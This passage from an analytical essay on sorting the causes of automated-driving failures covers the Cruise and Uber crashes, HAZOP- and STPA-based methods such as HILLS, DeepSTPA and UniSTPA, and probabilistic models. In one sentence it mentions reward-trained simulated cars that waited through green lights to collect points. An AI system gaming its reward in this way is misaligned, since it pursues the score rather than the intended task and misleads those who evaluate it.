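| −7.9 | 9 km/h | The pedestrian enters the crosswalk while the robotaxi and a Nissan in the next lane accelerate towards it |
| −5.3 | 22 km/h | She leaves the robotaxi's lane; the Nissan's lane is next |
| −2.9 | 28 km/h | The Nissan hits her |
| −0.78 | 30 km/h | She enters the robotaxi's lane about 6.6 m ahead |
| −0.25 | 31 km/h | The robotaxi sends steering and braking commands |
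| 0 | 30 km/h | The robotaxi hits her but registers a side impact |
| 1.78 | 0 km/h | It stops with her underneath |
| 1.83 | Up to 12 km/h | It starts to pull over |
| 8.8 | 0 km/h | It stops again after dragging her about 6 m |

Exponent concluded that the robotaxi would have avoided her if it had started braking as soon as she entered its lane. But braking from 30 km/h at 7 m/s² takes 4.8 m, which leaves only about 0.2 seconds for the software and the brakes to respond.

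The car had better chances earlier. At 4.8 seconds before impact, its predictions for the Nissan and the pedestrian were consistent with a collision, but the software did not account for the possibility that the two might collide. When the Nissan hit her, the robotaxi was about 23 m from where it would later hit her, and it could have stopped in about 12 m, even with a one-second delay. Instead, it held its speed and then accelerated slightly, while its tracking of the pedestrian became intermittent.

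The pullover was supposed to bring the car to a minimal risk condition. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three errors from Exponent's analysis that led the car to keep moving: it did not detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about its own position. The car stopped early only because it detected unusual wheel slip caused by the trapped woman. Otherwise it might have dragged her up to 30 m.

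| Finding | Class | How certain the class is |
|---|---|---|
| The robotaxi sped up while the pedestrian was crossing its lane | Inadequate design: missing requirement | Fairly clear: the network correctly predicted that she would leave the lane, but nothing made the car slow down for her |
| The software did not consider a collision between the Nissan and the pedestrian | Inadequate design: missing requirement | Fairly clear: it already had both predicted paths |
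| It lost track of her after the first collision | Inadequate off-line procedures or inadequate design | Open: the network may have lacked examples, or the tracking method may have been too weak |
| It registered a side impact | Inadequate on-line procedures: foreseeable event | Disputable: the car's own body partly hid her from the lidar, which is a matter of sensor placement |
| It moved again 0.05 seconds after stopping | Inadequate on-line procedures: foreseeable event | Clear: remaining still did not require the car to recognise her |
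| It was wrong about its own position | Inadequate off-line or on-line procedures | Open: Koopman describes a mapping error, but the positioning software may also have contributed |

The fifth finding has the simplest remedy, which is to make the car wait for a remote assistant's permission to move after every suspected collision. Assistants connected to the car's video and sound within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over. If it had waited, they would probably have kept it still. This rule would sometimes leave a car blocking traffic after a harmless bump, but that is usually a smaller risk than driving over somebody.

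The dragging does not belong under unforeseeable events. Some employees considered it unrealistic to track a pedestrian through such an impact, and one called the scenario an "insane hypothetical". The exact sequence was rare, but a broader description, that the car has just hit something and a person may be underneath, would have been enough to justify staying still.

Regulatory documents support parts of this sorting. Cruise recalled the collision detection software in 950 driverless systems and estimated that all of them had the defect. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* identifies the response after a collision as the danger, but the field for the cause contains only "NR". A recall can therefore show which part needs correcting but not whether the weakness came from the design, the data or the on-line procedure. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE23018-02* (2023) also covers the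 period before the impact, since it asks more generally about Cruise cars that might not be careful enough around pedestrians in the road.

The commissioned reports have limits as evidence. Exponent found no hardware or software failure, but both Exponent and the law firm Quinn Emanuel excluded safety engineering practice from their work. Quinn Emanuel's report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, draws on more than 205,000 documents and interviews with 88 current or former employees and contractors, but no interviews with regulators. Bryant Walker Smith (2024) notes that Quinn Emanuel's clients included GM, and that its report covers Cruise's internal discussions at length but none of GM's.

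### What counts of causes show

Two crashes are too few to show which causes are common. In Fu and colleagues' much larger count of California disengagements, functional insufficiencies outnumbered system faults five to one. Fewer than 10 per cent of the reports were too unclear to classify. If the split were 75 per cent insufficiencies, 15 per cent faults and 10 per cent unclear, insufficiencies would still be three times as common as faults even if every unclear report involved a fault.

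This calculation cannot correct for the way companies describe their own failures. Fu and colleagues counted a fault only when a company clearly reported one. A company that writes "poor planned path" might mean a programming error, a gap in the training data or a traffic rule that nobody included. The reports also vary in detail, so a comparison between companies may mostly reflect how each company writes its reports.

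The categories do not match the four classes either. System faults are only part of the on-line class, and functional insufficiencies can come from design, off-line procedures or a missing response to a foreseeable event. The five-to-one ratio therefore does not show whether better data or better requirements would prevent more disengagements.

To compensate for vague reports, Fu and colleagues also watched 32 public videos of road tests, lasting just over ten hours and covering nine brands. They compared the view outside with the car's display and found 71 scenarios with a wrong output, such as a missed object. They judged that 62 (87 per cent) could have led to a collision or another hazardous situation if the driver had not intervened or other road users had behaved differently.

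That percentage depends on the observers' judgement and on which drives people chose to publish. The method can show only that an output was wrong. Finding the root causes would have required information from inside the software, so Fu and colleagues sorted the errors by what the system got wrong, such as the position of an object or the planned path.

Crash counts can miss a serious weakness. Before the Tempe crash, Uber recorded 37 crashes and incidents with its cars in automated mode between September 2016 and March 2018. In 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car, 25 times from behind. The test car hit something in only two. It hit a bent bollard in one, and in the other it hit a parked car after the supervisor had taken over to avoid an oncoming vehicle. The software lost an object's history when its classification changed, but a manager who read only these totals could not have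 learned this and might have concluded that other drivers were the main problem.

### When one failure fits two classes

An analyst can attribute almost any network error on the road to missing training data. If the system mistakes a woman with a bicycle for a vehicle, the analyst can say that the training set needed more people pushing bicycles. The same argument applies to a pedestrian in glare or one lying under a car. The analyst could also blame the design for each of these errors, because a different sensor or tracking method might have prevented it. If a category of cause fits every failure, it doesn't help engineers decide what to change.

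In its Tempe investigation, the NTSB says the system failed to classify the woman as a pedestrian because she was crossing away from a crosswalk, which the design did not take into account. Elsewhere it notes that the system could identify pedestrians and that identifying objects is difficult for any automated driving system. The first explanation suggests a missing requirement, while the second is also consistent with a gap in the training data.

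The published evidence does not settle the matter. Appicharla (2025), in *From Nobel Prize(s) to Safety Risk Management*, criticises the NTSB because it did not examine the learning algorithms, state whether the training data had omissions or ask Uber for this information. The criticism is fair when the aim is to sort causes. It matters less for the NTSB's main recommendations, which concern how companies and states manage the risk of tests on public roads, whatever the source of a wrong classification.

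One reply to the boundary problem is that a failure needs both a latent weakness and a trigger, which resemble ISO's functional insufficiency and triggering condition. *Accident Case Study Analysis of Developmental Automated Driving System Collison* (Appicharla, 2024) uses a similar distinction from the psychologist James Reason, who separated latent failures from active ones by who commits them and how long they take to have an effect.

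On this view, one failure can correctly appear in two classes. The weakness goes under design or off-line procedures, and the trigger goes under foreseeable or unforeseeable events. In Tempe, one weakness was that the software discarded an object's history when its classification changed. The trigger was a person pushing a bicycle across the road at night, whom the software kept reclassifying. The next table shows why it helps to record both.

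| What the record contains | What engineers would probably do | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Only the trigger | Collect images of people pushing bicycles and retrain | Somebody with a pushchair or a loaded trolley could lose their history in the same way |
| Only the weakness | Keep the history when the classification changes | Testers would not know which road users to try first |
| Both | Keep the history and test it with many road users who are hard to classify | Combinations that nobody thought to test |

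Recording both also separates how often a situation occurs from how often the software gets it wrong. Suppose a car meets someone pushing a bicycle across its path once per 10,000 km and wrongly predicts one in 50 of these crossings. It will make the error once per 500,000 km on average. Developers can reduce the share of wrong predictions by improving the software, but they can reduce the number of encounters only by restricting where or when the car drives.

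The reply only partly solves the problem, because the weakness itself can still fit two classes. To help decide between them, engineers can retrain the network with the supposedly missing examples, change nothing else, and test it on new recordings. If most of the errors disappear, the training content was probably part of the cause. If they remain, the labels, the sensors or the software's structure become more likely explanations.

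Waymo's reported trouble with school buses is harder to classify. School buses are foreseeable, so the cause belongs in one of the other three classes. Training the cars failed to fix the problem, which is weak evidence that the cause wasn't just a shortage of examples, but the training may have used too few recordings or the wrong kind. A missing rule about when traffic must stop for a stopped bus would produce the same behaviour.

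Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash does not settle the question either. In the simulation, software from September 2018 correctly classified the woman from about 88 m away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and braked in time. But Uber had changed several parts of the software since the crash, so the result does not show how much any one change contributed.

A system problem during the drive can also look like a training gap. In simulations by Fu and colleagues, an overloaded graphics processor sometimes dropped a video frame, and the driving software then missed one or more objects. Someone who saw only the missed objects might have ordered more training images, so investigators need records of processor load and lost frames as well as the network's output.

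Anyone who blames a crash on missing data should be able to name the missing examples, such as people pushing bicycles at night, and show that the team could reasonably have collected them before release. Saying that the network needed "more examples of whatever went wrong" is too vague to meet this condition.

### Organisational and human causes

According to the NTSB, the probable cause of the Tempe crash was the supervisor's failure to watch the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her. This cause fits none of the four classes well. The on-line class covers part of it, since inattention is foreseeable and the car could have detected it. Uber later installed a camera that sounds a chime when the person in the driver's seat looks away for several seconds. But the class does not cover why the supervisor used her phone, or why the company relied so heavily on one person.

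The NTSB linked the operator's distraction to automation complacency, the tendency of people to monitor a system less carefully when it rarely fails. She had completed the route 73 times in automated mode. Better software can therefore weaken the human safeguard. If a network fails one-tenth as often, but the operator catches 50 per cent of failures instead of 90, uncaught failures drop by only half.

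Management decisions made matters worse. In autumn 2017, Uber cut the crew of each test car from two people to one so that it could run more cars. It filmed the supervisors but rarely reviewed the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it identified 18 supervisors who had broken its phone rules, so it had evidence of the problem before the crash.

The NTSB traced these decisions to an inadequate safety culture. Uber's group had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division, no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was to assess the risk of road tests. The NTSB also criticised Arizona for having no process for approving such tests.

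Unlike a missing requirement, a weak safety culture can lead to causes in several classes at once. A company without independent safety staff is more likely to disable emergency braking without fully replacing it, accept a risky braking procedure and leave monitoring to one person. A hazard analysis could note the organisational condition beside each technical cause, because treating it as a fifth class would hide these connections.

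Appicharla warns of hindsight bias, in which people who know the outcome exaggerate what others should have foreseen. This bias could lead investigators to find a poor safety culture after any accident. The NTSB's finding is fairly strong in this respect, because the posts were missing and the recordings unreviewed before the crash. Appicharla's claim that the designers suffered from particular mental biases is weaker, since it rests on a desk study of published information.

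At Cruise, the organisational failures that Quinn Emanuel examined came after the crash. By the next morning, more than 100 employees knew that the car had dragged the pedestrian, but the company's representatives did not point this out in their first meetings with state and federal regulators. They intended regulators to see it in a video, but internet problems probably prevented or hampered a full viewing in three of the meetings. The California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise acknowledges that the department did so partly because it believed the company had not disclosed the dragging.

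This conduct did not cause the woman's injuries, so it does not belong in a list of the crash's causes. It could contribute to a later crash, though, because a regulator that does not know about a dangerous pullover maneuver cannot order a company to stop using it.

Deliberate attacks also fall outside the four classes. An attacker may exploit the same weakness that causes accidental failures, for example by displaying an image that makes the car's classification of an object keep changing. But the attacker chooses the trigger and can repeat it, so a weakness that ordinary traffic would expose once in 500,000 km could cause a failure every time a car passes the same spot.

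## Other classifications and the completeness of causal factor lists

Some other classifications include deliberate attacks and divide the accidental causes differently. Most of them sort causes by the stage of development or the part of the network in which they arise. The people who devised these methods also ran nearly all of the published tests, so the contents of the lists are easier to compare than their effectiveness.

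### HILLS: guide words at three levels

HAZOP comes from the chemical industry, where the guide word "less" might mean too little water in a tank. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Ryan Conmy and colleagues, 2022) adapts it for systems that use machine learning. Its method, HILLS, applies guide words at three levels. The system level covers the user, the hardware and the data links. The lifecycle level covers development work such as collecting data, labelling it and choosing training settings. The inner level covers the network, layer by layer if it has up to five layers and in blocks of layers if it has more.

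"Less" at the lifecycle level means too little data. New guide words include "wrong", "incomplete", "incapable" (for data that nobody can label) and "perturbed" (for data that an attacker has changed).

Qi and colleagues tried HILLS on an underwater vehicle that uses a camera and an object-detection network to find and enter a dock. At the system level, they applied "no" to the flow of images. If the images stop and the vehicle does nothing, the current can push it off course, so they suggested acoustic guidance as a backup. At the lifecycle level, "wrong label" led to low accuracy. They call this a latent hazard because a bad label cannot cause harm directly.

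The inner level contains causes that few other lists include. A network may have too few layers. A pooling layer, which condenses the image data, may discard detail that later layers need. Training steps that are too large can leave some of the network's units permanently inactive. Under the four classes, the layer problems would fall under inadequate design and the training steps under off-line procedures, but an engineer could not tell from those classes which setting to check.

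HILLS is less clear about when a cause arises. Its lifecycle level includes localisation, the vehicle's estimate of its own position, which is made while the vehicle operates under water. The same level therefore contains both design-time causes, such as a labeller's mistake, and runtime causes, such as a sensor breakdown at sea.

### DeepSTPA and UniSTPA: developers inside the control loop

STPA can also cover development if analysts draw a larger control structure. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with machine learning. Only two modelled the development process as well as operation, and none examined the inside of the network. An analysis that models only operation can find that a detector misses pedestrians, but its control structure leaves out the people who labelled the images.

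DeepSTPA extends STPA by adding developers to the control structure as controllers, so choosing a training setting becomes a control action that can be unsafe. The main example is an emergency brake trained with reinforcement learning. Its network estimates the future reward of each possible action, and the software picks the action with the highest estimate.

Ordinary STPA can find that this brake does not send the correct signal. DeepSTPA traces the error to an incomplete reward function, a wrong training setting, a layer that extracts too little detail from its input, or a wrong estimate of the best action's value. The proposed remedies for a wrong estimate are more varied training data, a better balance between trying new actions and repeating good ones, reuse of past experience, and extra rewards. These standard techniques would suit almost any network of this type, so the analysis does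 not show which of them this brake needs. Extra rewards can also cause new problems, as with the simulated cars that waited through green lights to collect points.

In *UniSTPA*, Kou, Lyu and colleagues (2025) apply a similar idea to a Level 3 motorway function. The function's end-to-end model still has separate modules for perception, navigation, and prediction and planning. They divide the model's life cycle into information gathering, data preparation, closed-loop training, verification and deployment, and look for unsafe control actions in each stage.

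Eleven of their 14 published examples arise before deployment. In one, the developers leave out tunnel entrances, where the light changes abruptly. In another, training gives too much weight to fast cruising and too little to merging safely from a ramp. The verification stage adds errors that DeepSTPA's published example does not cover, such as a program that scores emergency manoeuvres too highly or a validator that overlooks conflicts in dense traffic.

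UniSTPA's stages do not always match the division between design time and runtime either. Data preparation, for example, handles recorded data early in development and live data once the car is on the road. A sensor calibration error in this stage might have distorted the training data, which would call for retraining the network, or it might have developed later in one customer's car, which would then need servicing.

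### Weaknesses of networks and sources of hazardous events

A list of causal factors can also leave out the control loop and describe only what tends to go wrong with networks. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, by engineers at Bosch, takes this approach and lists 14 concerns in four groups.

| Group | Concerns |
|---|---|
| Open-world context | The ODD is hard to specify; the data do not cover it; the world changes over time |
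| Data preparation | Leakage between data sets; poor labels; bias; mismatch between the data and the car's surroundings or sensors |
| Characteristics of the network | Side effects of choices in model building; unreliable uncertainty estimates; brittleness; incomprehensibility |
| Analysis and evaluation | Mismatch between intended, specified and actual behaviour; measures that ignore safety; unknown results in rare cases |

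The third group has no close equivalent in the other lists. It includes brittleness, which means that a small change to the input can greatly change the output. The catalogue describes a network that detected a monkey as a person after someone pasted a guitar over it. Nobody in particular made a mistake here, so it is hard to say who could have removed the cause. An analyst using the four classes would probably choose inadequate design, reasoning that the architecture should not have relied on one brittle network.

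The engineers deliberately leave the choice of remedies to later work and accept that the concerns overlap. The overlap does little harm when a team is looking for weaknesses, but it would distort a count of crash causes. The catalogue covers only perception networks that learn from labels, including software-generated ones, so it would need further entries to cover an end-to-end model or the reward-trained brake.

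Törngren and colleagues, whose safety supervisor was described earlier, classified problems for a different purpose: to decide which part of the car should detect each one during a drive. They distinguished random hardware faults, systematic faults, performance limitations and operational situations, such as another driver's careless manoeuvre. The main driving system handles operational situations. Both it and the supervisor check for hardware and systematic faults in the main system. Neither can reliably detect faults that affect both at once, so the design has to address those.

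Performance limitations are the unresolved case, as Törngren and colleagues leave open where responsibility for them lies. A supervisor with simpler and more cautious perception might catch some of them, but it might also brake for obstacles that do not exist.

### One labelling error in six classifications

Suppose labellers skipped people half hidden by parked cars, so the network learned to ignore them and the emergency brake does not react to one. The table applies each classification to this error.

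| Classification | Where the error belongs | What the analysts would probably do next |
|---|---|---|
| Four classes | Inadequate off-line procedures: labelling | Change the instructions, correct the labels and retrain |
| HILLS | Lifecycle level: "wrong label" | Check the labels for plausibility and set a minimum reliability for critical objects |
| DeepSTPA | Data preparation: unsafe action by a developer | Write a labelling requirement and trace the error's path to the brake |
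| UniSTPA | Closed-loop training: cause of poor detection | Write an annotation standard and build a special data set |
| Safety concerns | Data preparation: insufficient labelling quality | Check the test labels too, then look for remedies |
| Sources of hazardous events | Performance limitation of the main driving system | Consider different sensing in the supervisor |

Two rows go beyond the published examples. The emergency brake in DeepSTPA learns from rewards rather than labels. UniSTPA mentions poor annotation as a reason for missing small obstacles such as debris, not pedestrians.

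Five of the six classifications trace the failure to the labels. DeepSTPA and UniSTPA place the labels in different stages, but this hardly matters if the same team handles both stages. The safety-concern catalogue also points to the test labels, which may omit the same partly hidden people, so that testing misses the error and it only appears once the car is on the road.

The last row differs because it concerns detection during the drive. It also shows that the boundary problem from the crash investigations can have practical consequences. The supervisor has to look for the labelling error if the analysts call it a systematic fault, but nobody clearly has this task if they call it a performance limitation.

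### Evidence on completeness

A long list can still be incomplete, since a list can grow without covering anything new. The safety-concern catalogue grew from nine entries to 14, but only two of the 14 were new. Six of the original entries stayed the same, and the other three became six when the engineers split or extended them.

*Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (Graubohm, Loba et al., 2023) shows more clearly how an analysis grows and where it can go wrong. It applies STPA to a Level 4 vehicle and considers a single hazard, in which the vehicle comes too close to a pedestrian.

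| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Hazardous behaviour | 2 forms: the vehicle does not brake to a stop for a person in its lane, or it leaves its lane towards someone nearby |
| Unsafe control actions | 14, of which they studied the 12 that did not involve a remote operator's error |
| Loss scenarios | 103 |
| Scenarios left after removing those caused by faults | 55 |
| Triggering conditions | 18, such as low sun or a dirty vehicle |

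Some triggering conditions are linked to more than 40 scenarios each, and some scenarios to as many as 14 conditions. Each link includes the functional insufficiency that connects the condition to the scenario, so engineers can trace it in both directions. For example, low sun dazzles the sensors, the perception is not robust enough against it, and the vehicle reacts too late.

The number 18 depends on how finely they divided the conditions. They treated rain as one condition, whereas ISO 21448 suggests separate entries for rain, sleet, hail and several other kinds of weather. They also searched mainly for events outside the vehicle. This can reveal that perception cannot cope with low sun, but not the missing training images or poor labels that might explain the weakness. DeepSTPA and UniSTPA extend the analysis to such causes.

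Graubohm and colleagues consider the first row of the table the critical one. If analysts forget a form of hazardous behaviour, they also miss every unsafe control action and scenario that would have followed from it. In the San Francisco crash, a few months after the paper's publication, the robotaxi had already stopped and then moved off with a person underneath. Neither of the two forms of hazardous behaviour describes this well, so an analysis that began with them could easily have missed the dragging. The example was only meant to try out the method, but a development team could make the same omission.

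They also point out that STPA, contrary to a common misunderstanding, finds causes for the hazards that analysts name at the start, not the hazards themselves. They conclude that how to check an STPA's thoroughness and how to scale it up remain unsolved problems.

Two teams can check how complete their lists of causes are by analysing the same system separately. Suppose team A finds 60 causes, team B finds 50, and 30 appear on both lists. Team B has found half of team A's causes. If it also found half of all causes, there are about 100 in total. Together the teams have found 80, so about 20 are missing. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate how many fish live in a lake.

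The estimate assumes that the teams' oversights are independent. Two teams with the same handbook and guide words will tend to overlook the same causes, which makes the lists look more complete than they are. The teams also have to decide whether "fog" on one list matches "poor visibility" on the other. Even so, a small overlap would be a clear warning that the lists are incomplete.

### Agreement between analysts, effort and use in industry

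The HILLS, DeepSTPA and UniSTPA papers each describe an analysis by the people who devised the method, and none reports a trial in which a second team repeated it. How well two analysts would agree is therefore unknown, though there are signs that they might not.

Qi and colleagues call the choice of guide words in HILLS quite subjective. One analyst might classify the missing label for the half-hidden pedestrian as "wrong", because somebody forgot to draw the box, while another might choose "incapable", because too little of the person was visible to label. The choice would matter little here, since the published table gives the same remedies for both. It matters more when analysts connect the levels, which HILLS does partly by matching guide words. Qi and colleagues concede that this matching works only if the analysts used identical words. Törngren and colleagues likewise report many lengthy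 discussions about which part of the car should be responsible for what.

The published comparisons between methods are also weak. For DeepSTPA, Qi and colleagues compared their results with an earlier STPA of a minimal emergency brake. They rated ordinary STPA as finding hazards and their causes "partially" and DeepSTPA as finding them "comprehensively". They did not count the causes each method missed, and DeepSTPA used a much more detailed diagram. The result shows that a larger diagram leads to more entries, as expected, but not that the extra entries prevent accidents.

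Kou and colleagues rated ordinary STPA as "moderate" for learning-based systems and UniSTPA as "strong". Their comparison also includes fault trees, FMEA and HAZOP but omits DeepSTPA, the method most similar to UniSTPA. Ordinary STPA's time and cost are rated low in the DeepSTPA comparison and high in the UniSTPA one, and neither comparison gives hours of work. The ratings are best read as the developers' opinions about their own methods.

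Still, Qi and colleagues rate DeepSTPA as slower, more expensive and more difficult than STPA. Manufacturers have to take this seriously, because a team with a fixed number of days has less time to find other forms of hazardous behaviour if it also analyses pooling layers. HILLS is a reasonable compromise because analysts start at the system level and go deeper only if they cannot deal with all hazards there.

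Graubohm and colleagues also tried two software tools for STPA, but neither let them properly describe loss scenarios and link them to the other results, so they kept their own tables. Other researchers had criticised STPA for giving so little guidance that it turns into haphazard brainstorming. Graubohm and colleagues agree that the instructions are vague in places but reject that conclusion, because the method makes analysts search for causes of specific unsafe commands. Such a systematic search can still produce different results when different people carry it out.

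There is some evidence that industry uses these methods. Volkswagen employees supported Graubohm and colleagues' analysis as part of a joint project, and a publicly funded German project used the original safety concerns to organise its safety argument. Interview studies cited in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns* found that engineers want better tools, closer collaboration and a better understanding of what machine learning can and cannot do. This evidence shows demand for such methods, but not that any one of them finds more causes than the others.

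### Language models as analysts

A language model can fill in a table of guide words much faster than a team of engineers. *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Safety Analysis with Generative AI* (Abbaspour, Arab and Mousavi, 2024) describes software that drafts each step of a hazard analysis and risk assessment under ISO 26262. The software extracts functions from the product description, combines them with guide words such as "no", "late" and "inverted", derives hazards, rates them and proposes safety goals. An engineer can correct every draft, and the software logs the changes.

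The developers of this procedure compared it with a manual analysis of an emergency brake and reported that it took less time, covered more and revealed risks that people had not recognised. Because they were testing their own system, and because software can seem to cover more by rewording the same hazard, a convincing comparison would need outside reviewers to remove duplicates and reject false entries without knowing whether a person or the software had written them.

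Engineers need to check the ratings as carefully as the list. Because the integrity level depends partly on exposure, a plausible underestimate of how often a car drives in fog could lower the safety requirements. An engineer who has approved 200 good drafts may miss a bad one, much as the supervisor in Tempe had stopped watching a car that usually drove well.

This kind of assessment would also find our labelling error only in part. Applying "no" to the function "detect pedestrians" gives "pedestrian not detected", but the assessment covers malfunctions and their effects and does not trace them back to the training data. To find causes, the model would have to do something like STPA. The DeepSTPA survey lists one early attempt, a 2023 study that used ChatGPT for an STPA of an automated vehicle.

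Models may also help people become better analysts. Abbaspour and colleagues cite a study of 42 construction students at a US university in which lessons with ChatGPT improved their ability to recognise hazards. Language models have improved considerably since these studies, so the results are weak evidence of how accurate today's models would be. But checking whether a list is complete is as difficult as before. A model is trained on the same handbooks and accident reports that engineers read, and it may overlook the same causal factors.

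### Adding probabilities

None of these lists shows how likely its entries are. STPA leaves out probabilities on purpose because it is a worst-case method. Probabilities would also be hard to estimate for causes inside a network. A manufacturer can estimate how often a connector fails by observing thousands of connectors that wear out at different times. But a weakness caused by a labelling error is present from the first day in every car with the same network, and it has an effect only when a car encounters someone who triggers it.

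A fault tree can combine the probabilities of causes, but those probabilities have to be supplied. If two independent causes have probabilities p and q, the probability of failure is 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q) when either cause is enough to produce it, and pq when both are necessary. The DeepSTPA survey includes a study that combines STPA with fault trees for mobile robots and another that uses stochastic Petri nets, which model a system's random transitions between states.

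The difficulty for neural networks is the assumption that failures are independent. A Bayesian network can drop this assumption by including the factors that failures share. Each cause or effect is a node, arrows show which nodes influence which, and a table for each node gives its probabilities for every combination of values of the nodes that influence it.

A small example can reuse Li and colleagues' figures, in which children make up 2.9 per cent of pedestrians and the miss rate is 43.9 per cent for children and 23.8 per cent for adults. With one arrow from "child or adult" to "missed or detected", the network gives the following results for 10,000 pedestrians.

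| | Pedestrians | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 294 | 129 |
| Adults | 9,706 | 2,310 |
| Total | 10,000 | 2,439 |

Of the 2,439 missed pedestrians in the table, 129, or about 5 per cent, were children. Suppose that a car has two such detectors. A simple fault tree would multiply the overall miss rate of about 24 per cent by itself, which gives a probability of about 6 per cent that both detectors miss a pedestrian. For a child, the probability is 0.439 × 0.439, or about 19 per cent, even if the detectors' errors are otherwise independent. This is about three times the fault tree's figure.

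The example also shows why the arrows must represent causes if engineers are to base decisions on them. If training on more pictures of children reduced their miss rate to that of adults, the detectors would miss 59 fewer children in the example. If detectors miss children more often because they appear smaller in the image, as Li and colleagues suspect, more pictures might help little, although the table would look the same. Engineers can use a network built only from counts to predict who is likely to be missed, but not to choose between new training data and a better camera.

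Published networks for this purpose are at an early stage. For HILLS, Qi and colleagues drew part of a network that connects attacks, their causes and possible remedies across two levels, but they give only illustrative probabilities and describe practical use as an open challenge. Kou and colleagues cite two studies that combine STPA with Bayesian methods, one on risks to connected vehicles and the other on human error when a driver takes over at Level 3. The parking monitor by Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, described earlier, is more developed because it updates its estimates while the car drives.

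The size of the tables is another obstacle. A node with ten yes-or-no causes needs a table with 1,024 rows, and NHTSA's lane-centering list had 1,005 factors. If analysts assume that each cause acts separately, they need only about ten numbers, but the model then leaves out combinations such as the umbrella in low sun.

Leaving a cause off the list has the same effect on the calculation as giving it a probability of zero. Analysts can avoid this by adding a node for "other causes". Its probability has to come from outside the list, for example from the share of new types among the unusual events that a fleet records.
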